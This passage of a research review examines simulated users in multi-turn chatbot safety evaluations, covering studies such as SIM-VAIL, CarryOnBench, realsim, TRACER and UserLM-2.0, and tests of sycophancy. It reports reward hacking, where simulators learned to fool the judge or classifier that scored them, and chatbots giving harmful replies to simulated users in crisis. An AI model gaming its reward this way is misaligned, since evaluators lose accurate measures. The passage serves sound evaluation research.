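SIM-VAIL, a framework by Weilnhammer and colleagues, runs on Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user with 30 different profiles, and held three conversations per profile with each of nine target models. This produced 810 dialogues with a median length of eight exchanges. A judge model scored the target models' behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

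Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They rose as conversations went on. As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six kinds of aim. These conversations scored significantly lower, so the target models were responding to more than the aims. Among the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest.

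A SIM-VAIL dialogue ends when the simulated user judges that the target model has failed, or after ten exchanges. Stopping early saves effort, but one reviewer pointed out in the published peer reviews that a model might have corrected itself if the conversation had continued. Weilnhammer and colleagues had also repeated the last score up to the tenth exchange when they analysed how risk developed, so a single bad reply could look like a lasting failure. In response, they continued the shortened dialogues to ten exchanges and report that this had a negligible effect on the results. The reviewer also noted that some users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, and ten exchanges can't show how those conversations develop.

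Live simulation also lets researchers change one message and see what follows. Weilnhammer and colleagues took about 500 dialogues and found the first concerning reply in each, defined as one that scored at least 7. In one experiment, they replaced the user message before it with a calmer version, and the target model's new reply was much less concerning. In another, they rewrote the concerning reply to be safer and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the target model's replies averaged 0.41 points lower than in the unchanged conversations.

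The simulated user still had instructions to provoke a failure after a safer reply. A real person might calm down after a better answer, so the benefit in real use could be larger.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the simulated user and the best-scoring target model, so Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for favouritism by retesting it with GPT-5 as both the simulated user and the judge. Its average score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9 but was still better than the next-best model's original score of 3.02. They conclude that the good result did not depend on using related models. This is a little too strong, because they did not retest the other models, whose scores might also have changed. They also replaced the user and the judge together, so it is unclear which change raised the score.

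The editors asked for broader human validation, so the researchers recruited 27 doctors, 24 in the United Kingdom and three in the United States. The doctors rated 375 single exchanges without knowing the model, the profile or the automatic score. For each user message, they judged whether they could imagine a real person writing it to a chatbot. The average rating was 4.15 out of 5, and only 1 percent of ratings were "clearly artificial".

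The doctors also rated how concerning each reply was. Their ratings correlated with the judge model's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The judge model's ratings therefore matched a doctor's at least as well as another doctor's did, although neither correlation was strong. Of the 27 doctors, 17 gave no specialty and the other ten were general practitioners, non-specialist doctors and one anaesthesiologist, so none was known to be a mental-health specialist. They saw one exchange at a time, so they could not judge whether a whole conversation developed plausibly.

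Their ratings also don't show how common such messages are. In its announcement of the study, the University of Oxford warns against treating the results as estimates of how often concerning interactions occur in ordinary use, because the test deliberately puts chatbots under pressure. The paper describes the results as a "risk floor" and argues that even a modest risk per conversation matters when millions of people use chatbots. The term is reasonable if it means that chatbots can fail in at least this many ways, since 30 profiles can't cover everyone. But the real failure rate could be lower than the measured one, because a simulated user that tries to cause failures could easily produce more of them than real users do.

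Evaluators can at least measure the pressure simulated users apply as well as their realism. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had experts rate both during development. They also ran simulator ablations, which change or remove part of the simulator to see how much it matters.

A simulated user can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. If Marek promises to call his doctor as soon as the target model mentions withdrawal, he may be realistic, but the dialogue doesn't test how the model handles a user who insists. If he argues for ten exchanges, he tests the model's persistence but resembles fewer real patients. Which version of Marek is more useful depends on whether the evaluator wants to find failures or estimate how often they occur.

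Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also vary the user's age. Each scenario has a teenage and an adult version with the same goals, so a difference in results is easier to attribute to age. The benchmark covers 809 kinds of helpful or harmful behaviour, and the results come from 48,540 six-turn dialogues with ten models. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 percent of the evaluations of helpful behaviour and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 percent of the evaluations of harmful behaviour. The scenarios include adversarial goals, so the second figure doesn't measure how often chatbots avoid harm in ordinary conversations.

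### Fixed moves in generated words

A free simulated user makes two decisions at each turn. It decides what to do, such as answer a question or object, and then how to put it. If $m$ stands for the move and $h$ for the history, the probability of a message $u$ is

$$P_{\text{sim}}(u \mid h) = \sum_m P(m \mid h)\,P(u \mid m, h).$$

An evaluator can decide what each follow-up message conveys and leave only the wording to the language model. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Useless but Safe?* for CarryOnBench, a test of whether chatbots become more helpful when a user explains a harmless purpose. They argue that a model writing freely produces fluent but unrealistic messages, and that it doesn't reveal information systematically enough for a reproducible test.

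They began with 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and the purpose is a marketing course. After the first reply, the user makes a series of moves from a list of seven:

- three clarify the purpose, by explaining it, by repeating the request with the purpose included, or by turning to a related question;
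- two challenge the reply without adding information, by objecting or by rephrasing the request;
- two add nothing, by hesitating or by writing something like "I see, okay."

Zheng and colleagues combined these into 1,866 sequences and ran 5,970 dialogues of four to twelve turns, counting both sides. Gemini 3 Flash put each move into words based on the dialogue history. Three annotators assessed 425 user turns and rated 82.1 percent of them natural by majority vote. A twelve-turn dialogue has five generated user messages. If each independently had an 82.1 percent chance of seeming natural, all five would seem natural in only about 37 percent of such dialogues.

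To measure helpfulness, the researchers made a list of the harmless information each user needed, with 18 items on average, and counted how many the target model supplied. They also scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 and gave each dialogue the score of its worst reply. Averaged over the 14 models tested, the results were:

| What the user wrote | Needed information supplied | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
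| Original request only, one reply | 24% | 1.7 |
| Request with its purpose, one reply | 53% | 2.1 |
| Several turns, purpose clarified | 60% | 3.2 |
| Several turns, no clarification | 35% | 2.4 |

For 13 of the 14 models, clarifying the purpose over several turns produced more of the needed information than stating it at once. Zheng and colleagues suggest that accumulated context works better than an immediate explanation. But the difference may simply reflect the number of replies, since an item counts if it appears in any reply, and the longer dialogues average four replies instead of one. Even without clarification, the extra turns raised the average from 24 to 35 percent, an 11-point gain that is larger than the 7-point advantage of clarifying gradually. A fairer comparison would state the purpose at once and then add neutral messages until the two dialogues had the same number of replies.

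The harmfulness scores have the same problem, because the worst of several replies tends to be worse than a single reply. The two multi-turn conditions are easier to compare, since they use the same range of lengths. Clarification raised the average from 2.4 to 3.2, so some models apparently added harmful details after receiving a harmless explanation. Some models did this far more than others. Between the first reply and the end of a clarified dialogue, the share of cases with a reply scoring at least 4 rose from 7.9 to 12.2 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4 to 65 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B.

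The main advantage of fixed moves is that the evaluator can estimate each one's effect. A free simulated user would object mostly after refusals, so if the next reply was unhelpful, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the objection had caused this or the model would have refused anyway. In CarryOnBench, objections come at points chosen in advance. Explaining the purpose raised the share of information in the next reply by 16.4 points relative to the model's average. Repeating the request with the purpose included raised it by 14.9 points, but increased harmfulness more than twice as much. Challenges lowered the share by 7.1 points.

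Neutral acknowledgements lowered it by 16.1 points, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that models become more cautious when users disengage. The drop may just be because a user who says "I see, okay" isn't asking for anything, so a good reply can be short.

This design prevents the user from choosing a different move. If Marek's next move is an objection, the language model can phrase it to suit the target model's last reply, but it can't have him answer a question about his tablets or end the conversation once he is satisfied. A fixed sequence may have a user justify a request that the target model has already answered in full.

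The evaluator also has to choose how often each move occurs, and this choice can change how models rank. OLMo-3.1-32B had a lower harmfulness score than GPT-5.4 when users did not clarify their purpose (1.8 against 2.1), but a higher score when they did (3.1 against 2.7). If the results are averaged over both kinds of dialogue, the two models change places when roughly 40 percent of users clarify. In CarryOnBench, two thirds of the dialogues contain a clarification, a proportion set by the test's design. To determine which model is safer in use, an evaluator would need to know how often real users clarify their purpose.

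## How simulated users' messages differ from real ones

An evaluator can count how often users explain their purpose, give personal details or thank the assistant, both in recorded conversations with real users and in simulated dialogues. A simulated user has *level fidelity* if it shows a behaviour as often, on average, as real users do. Level fidelity is the easiest part of realism to measure, but a simulated user that has it may still show the behaviour at the wrong moments.

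### The same tasks with real and simulated users

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a framework called realsim to compare simulated users' messages with real ones. They selected 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. In each one, the user sent at least four messages about a single task. The tasks cover 16 domains, including job applications, travel, nutrition and mental health. A language model condensed each conversation into a description of fewer than 20 words, without personal details. A simulated user then pursued the described task with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

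Liu and colleagues tested seven simulators. Six were made by giving each of three general chat models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, two personas. The generic persona was just "a human user". The informed persona was a phrase of fewer than ten words that suited the task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes". Liu and colleagues told all six that people make typos, find typing a chore and spread information over several messages, but warned them not to overdo this. The seventh simulator was UserLM, which Naous, Laban and colleagues had trained to write the user's side of WildChat conversations.

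The comparison covers eight dimensions: length, language (readability and vocabulary), errors, intent, feedback, emotion, personal information and knowledge. The table shows results for five. In the last three columns, zero means the simulated users had the same mix of emotions, disclosures or feedback as the real ones, and a higher number means a larger difference.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Words per dialogue | Error rate | Emotion gap | Disclosure gap | Feedback gap |
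|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.2 | – | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.8 | 3.0 | 22.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 2.1 | 18.8 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 524 | 3.0 | 18.7 | 77.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 58.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 91.5 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 2.0 | 11.9 | 57.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 412 | 2.0 | 10.3 | 89.0 | 25.4 |

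All the general chat models wrote longer messages than real users did. Real users averaged about 21 words per message, while GPT-5.2 with an informed persona averaged about 300. UserLM's messages were too short, partly because Liu and colleagues followed its developers' recommendations and replaced any message outside the range of 3 to 25 words with a newly generated one. Its messages could therefore never include a long email or a set of medical notes.

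The chat models also made too few mistakes, except for GPT-5.2 with the generic persona, which came close to real users only on average. Its mean error rate was 9.9, compared with 9.2 for real users, but its individual rates would have to shift by an average of 4.0 to match the real distribution. Because that shift is much larger than the 0.7 difference between the means, some of its dialogues must have contained too many errors and others too few.

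Of the seven simulators, GPT-5.2 with an informed persona came closest to real users on emotion, closer even than UserLM, but it was the furthest from them on length and disclosure. An evaluator who checked only emotional tone would have judged it the most realistic.

Simulated users often talked about their supposed relationships, past actions and plans. The informed persona widened the disclosure gap by about 30 points in all three chat models, probably because it gave the simulated users more personal details to disclose. In the antidepressant example, a persona such as "a patient who stopped taking sertraline last week" might lead the simulated user to say so immediately. It would be harder to simulate a user like Marek, who waits until someone asks.

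Simulated users also praised the assistant much more than real users did. This finding is fairly reliable because the automatic labels for praise agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own labels on 90 conversations. Explicit criticism was so rare in that sample that the automatic labels for it are harder to trust.

Real users mostly looked up facts or had the assistant write something, while simulated users more often asked for an analysis or advice on how to do things. With job applications, for example, real users told the assistant to write or edit a résumé, but those simulated by GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve one.

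The short task descriptions may explain some of the differences. One real user had supplied a complete clinical case, with a cough, a fever and low blood pressure, but the task description included only the user's goal of analysing a patient's case and obtaining a diagnosis. UserLM then invented a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. Better imitation of real users' style would not have prevented this semantic drift.

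Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to talk to than real ones, so tests that use them may be too optimistic. They also caution that the two collections may not represent how people use chatbots today. The real users talked to older assistants than GPT-4o-mini, which could explain some of the differences in feedback. UserLM also had an advantage because some of the test conversations come from the collection it was trained on.

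### One message at a time

Once a simulated conversation diverges from the real one, it is hard to tell whether the user or the assistant caused the difference. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Real or Robotic?* by simulating a single turn. They gave language models the opening of a WildChat conversation, had them write the user's next message, and compared it with the one the person actually sent. The simulated and real messages agreed only weakly in style and content, though they matched more closely when the person already wrote somewhat like a language model.

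Ivey and colleagues used correlations, which measure whether simulated users vary in the same way as the real users they stand in for. If a tenth of real users and a tenth of simulated users write angry messages, the averages match even when the simulator makes the wrong users angry, but the correlation would be close to zero or negative. Realsim shows a similar weakness across domains. Real users write more for some kinds of task than for others, and the length of GPT-4o-mini's dialogues with the generic persona had practically no correlation with this pattern, while UserLM's correlation was 0.42.

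In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) studied people who look for information by talking to a search assistant. Their default simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 in the real messages. However, the organisers of a research competition wrote the real messages, which are therefore only a stand-in for what ordinary users would write.

To find out whether the messages differed in more than length, Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell them apart. It gives each message $u$ a score $s(u)$, which is higher if the message looks simulated. They report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen simulated message scores higher than a randomly chosen real one:

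$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(u_{\text{sim}}) > s(u_{\text{real}})\big)$$

An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every pair correctly. For the default simulated user, the AUC was 0.88, so the classifier would rank about 88 percent of pairs correctly, counting ties as half.

Simulated messages remained distinguishable from real ones even when they were shorter. When the researchers showed the simulator examples of real messages, its average message length fell to 12.3 words, but a classifier still separated simulated from real messages with an AUC of 0.94. Automatically revising the instructions over several rounds reduced the average to 11 words but made the simulated user more polite. About 39 percent of its messages contained polite phrases, compared with 21 percent before the revision and 12 percent of real messages. No set of instructions brought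 the AUC much below 0.85.

### Why a chat model makes an odd user

The usual explanation is that chat models are trained as assistants and keep those habits when they play a user. An assistant is supposed to be polite, thorough and cooperative, and to keep working until the task is done, whereas a user can send four words and leave out the important part. In AutoSim, the default simulated user often gave feedback or clarified something, as an assistant would, where a real searcher would have narrowed the search.

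If this explanation is right, a better assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to compare simulated replies with real ones. They found that GPT-5 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters were not much more convincing than a Qwen model with 8 billion. The two large models tended to write long, heavily qualified replies that sounded like an assistant's.

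Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for these habits inside a model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. At the start of each reflection they recorded the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state while it processes text. If $h(d, \text{user})$ and $h(d, \text{assistant})$ are the activations for conversation $d$ in a given layer, the average difference is what they call the user role vector:

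$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \big(h(d,\text{user}) - h(d,\text{assistant})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of conversations. Both reflections are about the same conversation, so the effect of its topic should largely cancel, leaving the difference between the roles.

The researchers then added a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model was writing:

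$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

For 100 tasks, the model wrote an opening request without being instructed to behave like a user. A judge model scored each request from 1 to 5, giving higher scores to requests that were briefer, more informal and contained less information at once. The average score was 1.51 with no push, 3.76 with a push of strength $\alpha = 0.3$ towards the user role, and 1.05 with an equally strong push towards the assistant role. The push towards the user role also worked better than instructing the model to write like a user.

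Jeong and colleagues next compared the vector with the directions in the model's activations that correspond to 20 assistant-like traits. Most of these directions pointed away from the user role, though none was close to its exact opposite. The directions for being accommodating, rational and cooperative pointed away most clearly. The user role also weakened as conversations went on. If this happens in other models, the simulated user in a long safety test could start out fairly convincing and end up closer to a second assistant.

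These experiments are good evidence that the model represents the two roles differently and that this difference affects its writing, but weaker evidence about where the habits come from. Extracting the same vector from a model before and after assistant training could show whether that training causes them. Most of the results also come from one fairly small model, and other language models produced the ratings.

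Pushing a model towards the user role is not yet a reliable remedy either. Jeong and colleagues tried it with simulated students in maths tutoring. Real students made a mistake in 9.7 percent of their messages. The simulated students did so in 12.7 percent, rising to 24.7 percent with the strongest push. But their rate of misunderstandings rose from 3.6 to 18.9 percent, closer to the real rate of 21.5 percent. They asked clarifying questions about twice as often as real students at every strength of push. A strong push also made them more like users in general, because they expressed their individual profiles less clearly.

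### Describing the user in more detail

A very short persona leaves the model to invent most of the user. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore built 7,275 profiles from real people's WildChat histories. GPT-4o read each person's messages and wrote up to 15 instructions about their habits, such as repeating words for emphasis or asking for more examples when unsatisfied. It illustrated each instruction with quotations from that person. The profiles also included an age, an occupation and other characteristics, some of them guessed.

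The researchers simulated 600 of the original conversations with and without these profiles. GPT-4o played both sides and also judged whether the simulated user matched the real one on five dimensions. With profiles, the average match rate rose from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. Technical knowledge raised both averages because it matched in about 93 percent of cases with or without a profile. On the other four dimensions, the average rose from about 7 to 33 percent. Language style remained the hardest to imitate, improving from 6.2 to 26.2 percent.

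Even these results may be slightly too favorable. Before each test, the researchers removed quotations taken from the test conversation but kept the instructions. For people with only one conversation, GPT-4o had derived all of those instructions from the same conversation it then had to reproduce.

The quotations also show the model how strongly to express a habit, which it tends to exaggerate without examples. Zhu and colleagues found that hand-written instructions, such as telling the model to be an angry customer, produced caricatures, sometimes with stage directions like "sniffling". Different models exaggerated the same instruction in different ways. Telling the model that Marek is anxious could therefore make him mildly worried with one simulator and constantly panicked with another.

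### Training on real users' messages

The alternative is to change the model itself. Developers normally train chat models to write the assistant's side of a conversation. Naous and colleagues instead trained UserLM to predict the user's next message from a description of the task and the conversation so far. Its messages were closer to real ones than the chat models' messages were on most of realsim's measures.

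Zerhoudi and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller set of messages. After they trained a small Qwen model on real search messages, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The trained simulator also refined searches, asked new questions and gave feedback in nearly the same proportions as the real users, but its vocabulary was still narrower.

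Zerhoudi and colleagues had three people read pairs of dialogues and pick out the human in each. With the default simulator, each person was right in at least 28 of 30 cases. With the trained one, they were right in only 4 to 11. Guessing would give about 15 correct answers, and the chance of getting four or fewer is about 3 in 100,000, so at least one reader probably noticed a real difference but mistook the simulator for the human. The researchers conclude instead that people could not tell the trained simulator from a real user.

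UserLM's main weakness is that it strays from the task. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) divided tasks into *subgoals*, the separate pieces of information the user has to convey. On average, UserLM conveyed only 64 percent of them, and 31 percent of its messages conveyed none. It sometimes ended the conversation before it had explained the request.

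Such an omission could harm a safety test more than stilted language does. If Marek never mentions that he has already stopped his tablets, even when the target model asks, the dialogue no longer tests the case it was written for, and testers would learn little from it about how the target model handles withdrawal.

### Rewards for passing as human

A person could write many different messages at the same point in a conversation. Training a simulator by rewarding only the recorded message treats all the others as mistakes. Wang and colleagues instead rewarded their simulator for writing something that could pass as the real person's reply.

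During training, a judge model saw some of the person's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. It gave a score $s$ from 1, if it was confident that the real reply was the human one, to 7, if it was confident that the simulated reply was. The reward was

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn the same reward. Without this cap, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real human's. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended.

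Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people to pick the human-written reply from a pair containing one real and one simulated reply. In chat conversations, people picked the simulated reply 57 percent of the time when the simulator had been rewarded for passing as human, 50 percent when it had been rewarded for matching the content of the real reply, and 49 percent when it had been trained only to imitate real messages. In Reddit discussions, they picked the simulated reply 50 percent of the time with the simulator rewarded for passing as human and 41 percent with the imitation-only model.

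If simulated replies were the same as real ones, people would choose them half the time, so a score of 57 percent may be slightly worse for a simulated user than 50. The confidence interval runs from about 52 to 62 percent, which suggests that the replies probably differed from real ones in a way that people associate with humans. The cap reduces this problem but may not remove it. The participants also judged one reply at a time, which is an easier test for the simulator than a whole conversation.

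### Learning from whole conversations

A simulated user can sound right in every message and still make the wrong decisions. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with real customer-service conversations in which a business hoped the user would leave their contact details. They wanted their simulator to reproduce the course of these conversations as well as the wording.

First, a language model read each real conversation and rated the user's willingness to commit at every turn. The researchers then trained a small model to write both the user's messages and these ratings. They had it talk to a fixed assistant and compared the result with the real conversation it had started from. The model earned a higher reward if its final rating matched the real one and if its ratings rose and fell in a similar way. The comparison allowed for small differences in timing but penalised differences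 in conversation length. Within each conversation, the method also gave less credit to turns after which the simulated ratings diverged from the real ones.

In 500 pairs of conversations, annotators correctly identified the human 49.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. They were right 61.8 percent of the time when the simulator had only been trained to imitate messages, and over 98 percent of the time when it was a general chat model. The chat models were easy to recognize because they wrote too neatly, gave too much information at once and cooperated too readily. They also broke character in about 40 percent of cases.

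The simulators' decisions varied much more than their style. In the real test conversations, 51 percent of users left their contact details. The rate ranged from 6 to 80 percent for general chat models, and was 12 percent for the simulator that had only learned to imitate messages and 50.5 percent for TRACER, the fully trained one. TRACER also predicted the outcome of individual conversations correctly 79 percent of the time, so its match with real users went beyond the overall rate.

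This method needs thousands of recorded conversations and an outcome that appears in the record. Chen and colleagues could see whether a customer left a phone number. A chat log usually doesn't show whether someone like Marek went back on his tablets or saw a doctor. It might show whether he agreed to, but people don't always do what they tell a chatbot they will.

### What UserLM-2.0 still gets wrong

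Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 to try to keep UserLM's natural style while staying on task. They trained it on nearly 200,000 WildChat conversations, then rewarded it for conveying the whole task, ending at the right time and sounding like a real user. A small classifier judged how real it sounded. When the classifier was fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

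They tested the result on 2,000 tasks. A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80 percent of the task, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying the task description, and had user messages that at least one of three automatic detectors classified as human-written. The table also gives the median number of words each kind of user needed to convey one subgoal.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Task conveyed | Passed as human | Valid conversations | Words per subgoal |
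|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to act as a user | 80% | 10% | 7% | 83 |
| Original UserLM | 64% | 50% | 13% | 204 |
| UserLM-2.0 before the rewards | 76% | 68% | 28% | 54 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88% | 72% | 46% | 59 |
| Real users | 96% | 100% | 80% | 34 |

The original UserLM wrote the fewest words of any simulator in realsim, but here it needed 204 words per subgoal. The two figures measure different things, and a user who writes short messages can still use many words for each useful piece of information if they keep changing the subject. The 25-word limit in realsim probably also kept UserLM's total there down.

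The rewards raised the share of valid conversations from 28 to 46 percent, mainly by keeping the simulator on task. They did less for naturalness. A conversation had to pass only one of the three detectors, and UserLM-2.0 improved on just one, a commercial product called Pangram. The researchers trained the strictest detector separately for each simulator, to recognize its patterns. That detector gave real conversations an average score of 96 for seeming human, while UserLM-2.0 scored 25 before the rewards and 9 afterwards.

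When Gul and colleagues rewarded the simulator for naturalness, as judged by a language model, at most 25 percent of its conversations passed as human, compared with 42 percent when they gave no reward for naturalness. The simulator had apparently learned the judge's criteria for sounding human, which made it easier for the detectors to spot.

UserLM-2.0 reproduces some user habits that general chat models get wrong. In real conversations, a third of the user's messages only repeated something the user had already said, and the figure for UserLM-2.0 was almost identical. Real users conveyed 56 percent of the task in their first message, and UserLM-2.0 came closer to this than two chat models, which conveyed 70 to 77 percent.

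The remaining gap between simulated and real users grows as tasks get harder. With a single subgoal, 91 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, slightly more than the real users' 88 percent. With seven subgoals, only 13 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82 percent of the real users'. Real users were also more concise than every simulator, using 34 words per subgoal while the closest simulator used 54. A safety case such as Marek's is nearer to the harder tasks because it depends on the drug, the dose, the date he stopped, his symptoms and whether he has told his doctor.

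Training on public logs raises a further problem for safety tests when toxic conversations are left out. Gul and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both excluded them from their WildChat data. A simulator trained on the remaining conversations can learn how people ask for help with an email or a recipe, but it has fewer examples of how they write when they are angry, abusive or trying to get something harmful.

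The classifier that rewarded UserLM-2.0 for sounding natural also took only the user's messages as input. The researchers left out the assistant's replies because, when they included them, the classifier could identify every simulated conversation from the assistant's style alone. Its score therefore could not reflect whether a message made sense as a response to the assistant. If Marek wrote "ok so its fine then", the message would get the same score whether the assistant had just approved of his plan or told him to call a doctor.

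## Whether simulated users react as real users do

A simulated user has *effect fidelity* if its behaviour changes as real users' does when the assistant's behaviour changes. For a behaviour $b$, such as objecting, and two kinds of reply $a$ and $a'$, this means

$$P_{\text{sim}}(b \mid a) - P_{\text{sim}}(b \mid a') = P(b \mid a) - P(b \mid a').$$

Level fidelity only requires the overall averages to match. Suppose real users object to 30 percent of warnings and 10 percent of approvals, and the target model gives equal numbers of both. Real users will object to 20 percent of its replies. A simulated user that objects to 20 percent of replies at random has perfect level fidelity with this model. But if the developer's next version always gives a warning, real users will object to 30 percent of its replies, while the simulated user will still object to 20 percent. The test would put too little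 pressure on the new version. Multi-turn safety tests need effect fidelity too, because evaluators use them to compare models that reply differently.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

When language models simulate the participants in a survey experiment, realistic answers are poor evidence that the simulated treatment effects are realistic. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models answer in place of 59,508 people from 62 countries. Each person had either done one of 11 exercises meant to change their views or behaviour on climate change, or been in a control group. Li and Ji measured how far the simulated answers were from the real ones, and how far the simulated effect of each exercise was from its real effect.

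The language models' average error was only 7 percent larger than that of two simple statistical models on individual answers, but 2.1 times as large on the estimated effects. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.10. Li and Ji chose a prompt by how well it reproduced the control group's answers, which is all a researcher can check before running an experiment. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

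A simulation can get average responses wrong and still get an effect right, because an effect is a difference between two averages, and an error that is the same in both cancels. Suppose an exercise raises people's average support for a policy from 50 to 55. A simulation that gives 40 and 45 is ten points too low each time but still finds the five-point effect. One that gives 52 both times is within three points of the real averages but shows no effect.

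Li and Ji used small, older models and survey questions about one subject, so their numbers don't transfer to safety dialogues. Their results are still a reason to measure reactions directly.

### The stance gap

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, selected WildChat conversations in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had explicitly challenged or endorsed it. Huang gave a simulated user each conversation up to that point and compared its next message with the one the real user had sent. A judge model labelled a message as *pushback* if the user doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

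For real and simulated users separately, the effect of the assistant's stance is

$$\Delta = P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{challenge}) - P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{endorsement}),$$

and the *stance gap* is $D = \Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}$. A negative $D$ means that simulated users react less to the assistant's stance than real users do. If a simulator pushes back ten points too often after both kinds of reply, the excess cancels.

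Real users pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. The main simulator, an OpenAI model that Huang calls Luna, pushed back after 27.1 percent of both. In percentage points,

$$D = (27.1 - 27.1) - (20.5 - 8.2) = -12.3,$$

with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −17 to −8. Luna pushed back too often overall, yet whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with it made no difference to the rate.

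Huang also tried four other simulators:

| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | $D$ (points) | Average excess pushback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | – | – |
| Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 | +12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 | +15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 | +26.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 | +18.2 |
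| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 | −5.0 |

The Claude models' $D$ values can't be calculated exactly from the first row because these models wrote messages for only 200 conversations, in which the real users' rates were slightly different. Haiku's results were too uncertain to distinguish it from either Luna or real users. Of the other four simulators, Luna reacted least realistically to the assistant's stance, but an evaluator who checked only the overall rate of pushback would have picked it because its rate was the most realistic.

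A small $D$ is also less reassuring when the levels are far apart. Real users in the smaller sample pushed back 2.3 times as often after a challenge as after an endorsement, but Sonnet did so only 1.5 times as often.

Luna's result depends partly on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2 percent of its messages complained that the assistant had misunderstood the request, often beginning with "I meant", compared with 5.7 percent of real users' messages. Huang labelled these messages as *repair*, but some of them just insist on the original request in other words. If a share $f$ of all repairs is really pushback, the stance gap in points becomes

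$$D = -12.2 + 14.8f.$$

When a model classified 40 of Luna's repairs for Huang, it labeled roughly 30 to 50 percent as disguised insistence, which puts $D$ between −8 and −5. $D$ would reach zero only if about 82 percent of the repairs were disguised insistence.

There are other reasons for caution about the size of the gap. The study is a preprint by a single author, and no people labelled the messages. With one alternative judge model, $D$ was near zero in 100 conversations. Huang also couldn't assign challenges and endorsements at random, and found them with different searches, so the two sets of conversations may differ in other ways. In the largest batch from a single search, $D$ was −8, with an interval that only just excluded zero. Huang planned the main comparison and four secondary tests after seeing preliminary results but before the final labelling. Most of the other analyses,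 including the comparison of simulators, are exploratory.

### Disputing what is false

Luna's reactions make more sense once the conversations are divided by whether the assistant was right, as judged by another model:

| What the assistant did | Real users' pushback | Luna's pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
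| Endorsed a correct position | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect position | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because the fall takes forever and the black hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross the edge. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, the simulated user, instead objected that the infinite time was only an artefact of the coordinate system, which refuted the position Luna was supposed to hold.

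This matters for tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One such test checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Luna objected to correct answers about as often as real users did, but to incorrect ones twice as often. Changing an incorrect answer after an objection is usually right, so a test that counts every change of mind as sycophancy penalises models for accepting valid corrections. Huang concludes that a simulated user like Luna mostly tests fact-checking, not whether a model can hold a position when someone disagrees.

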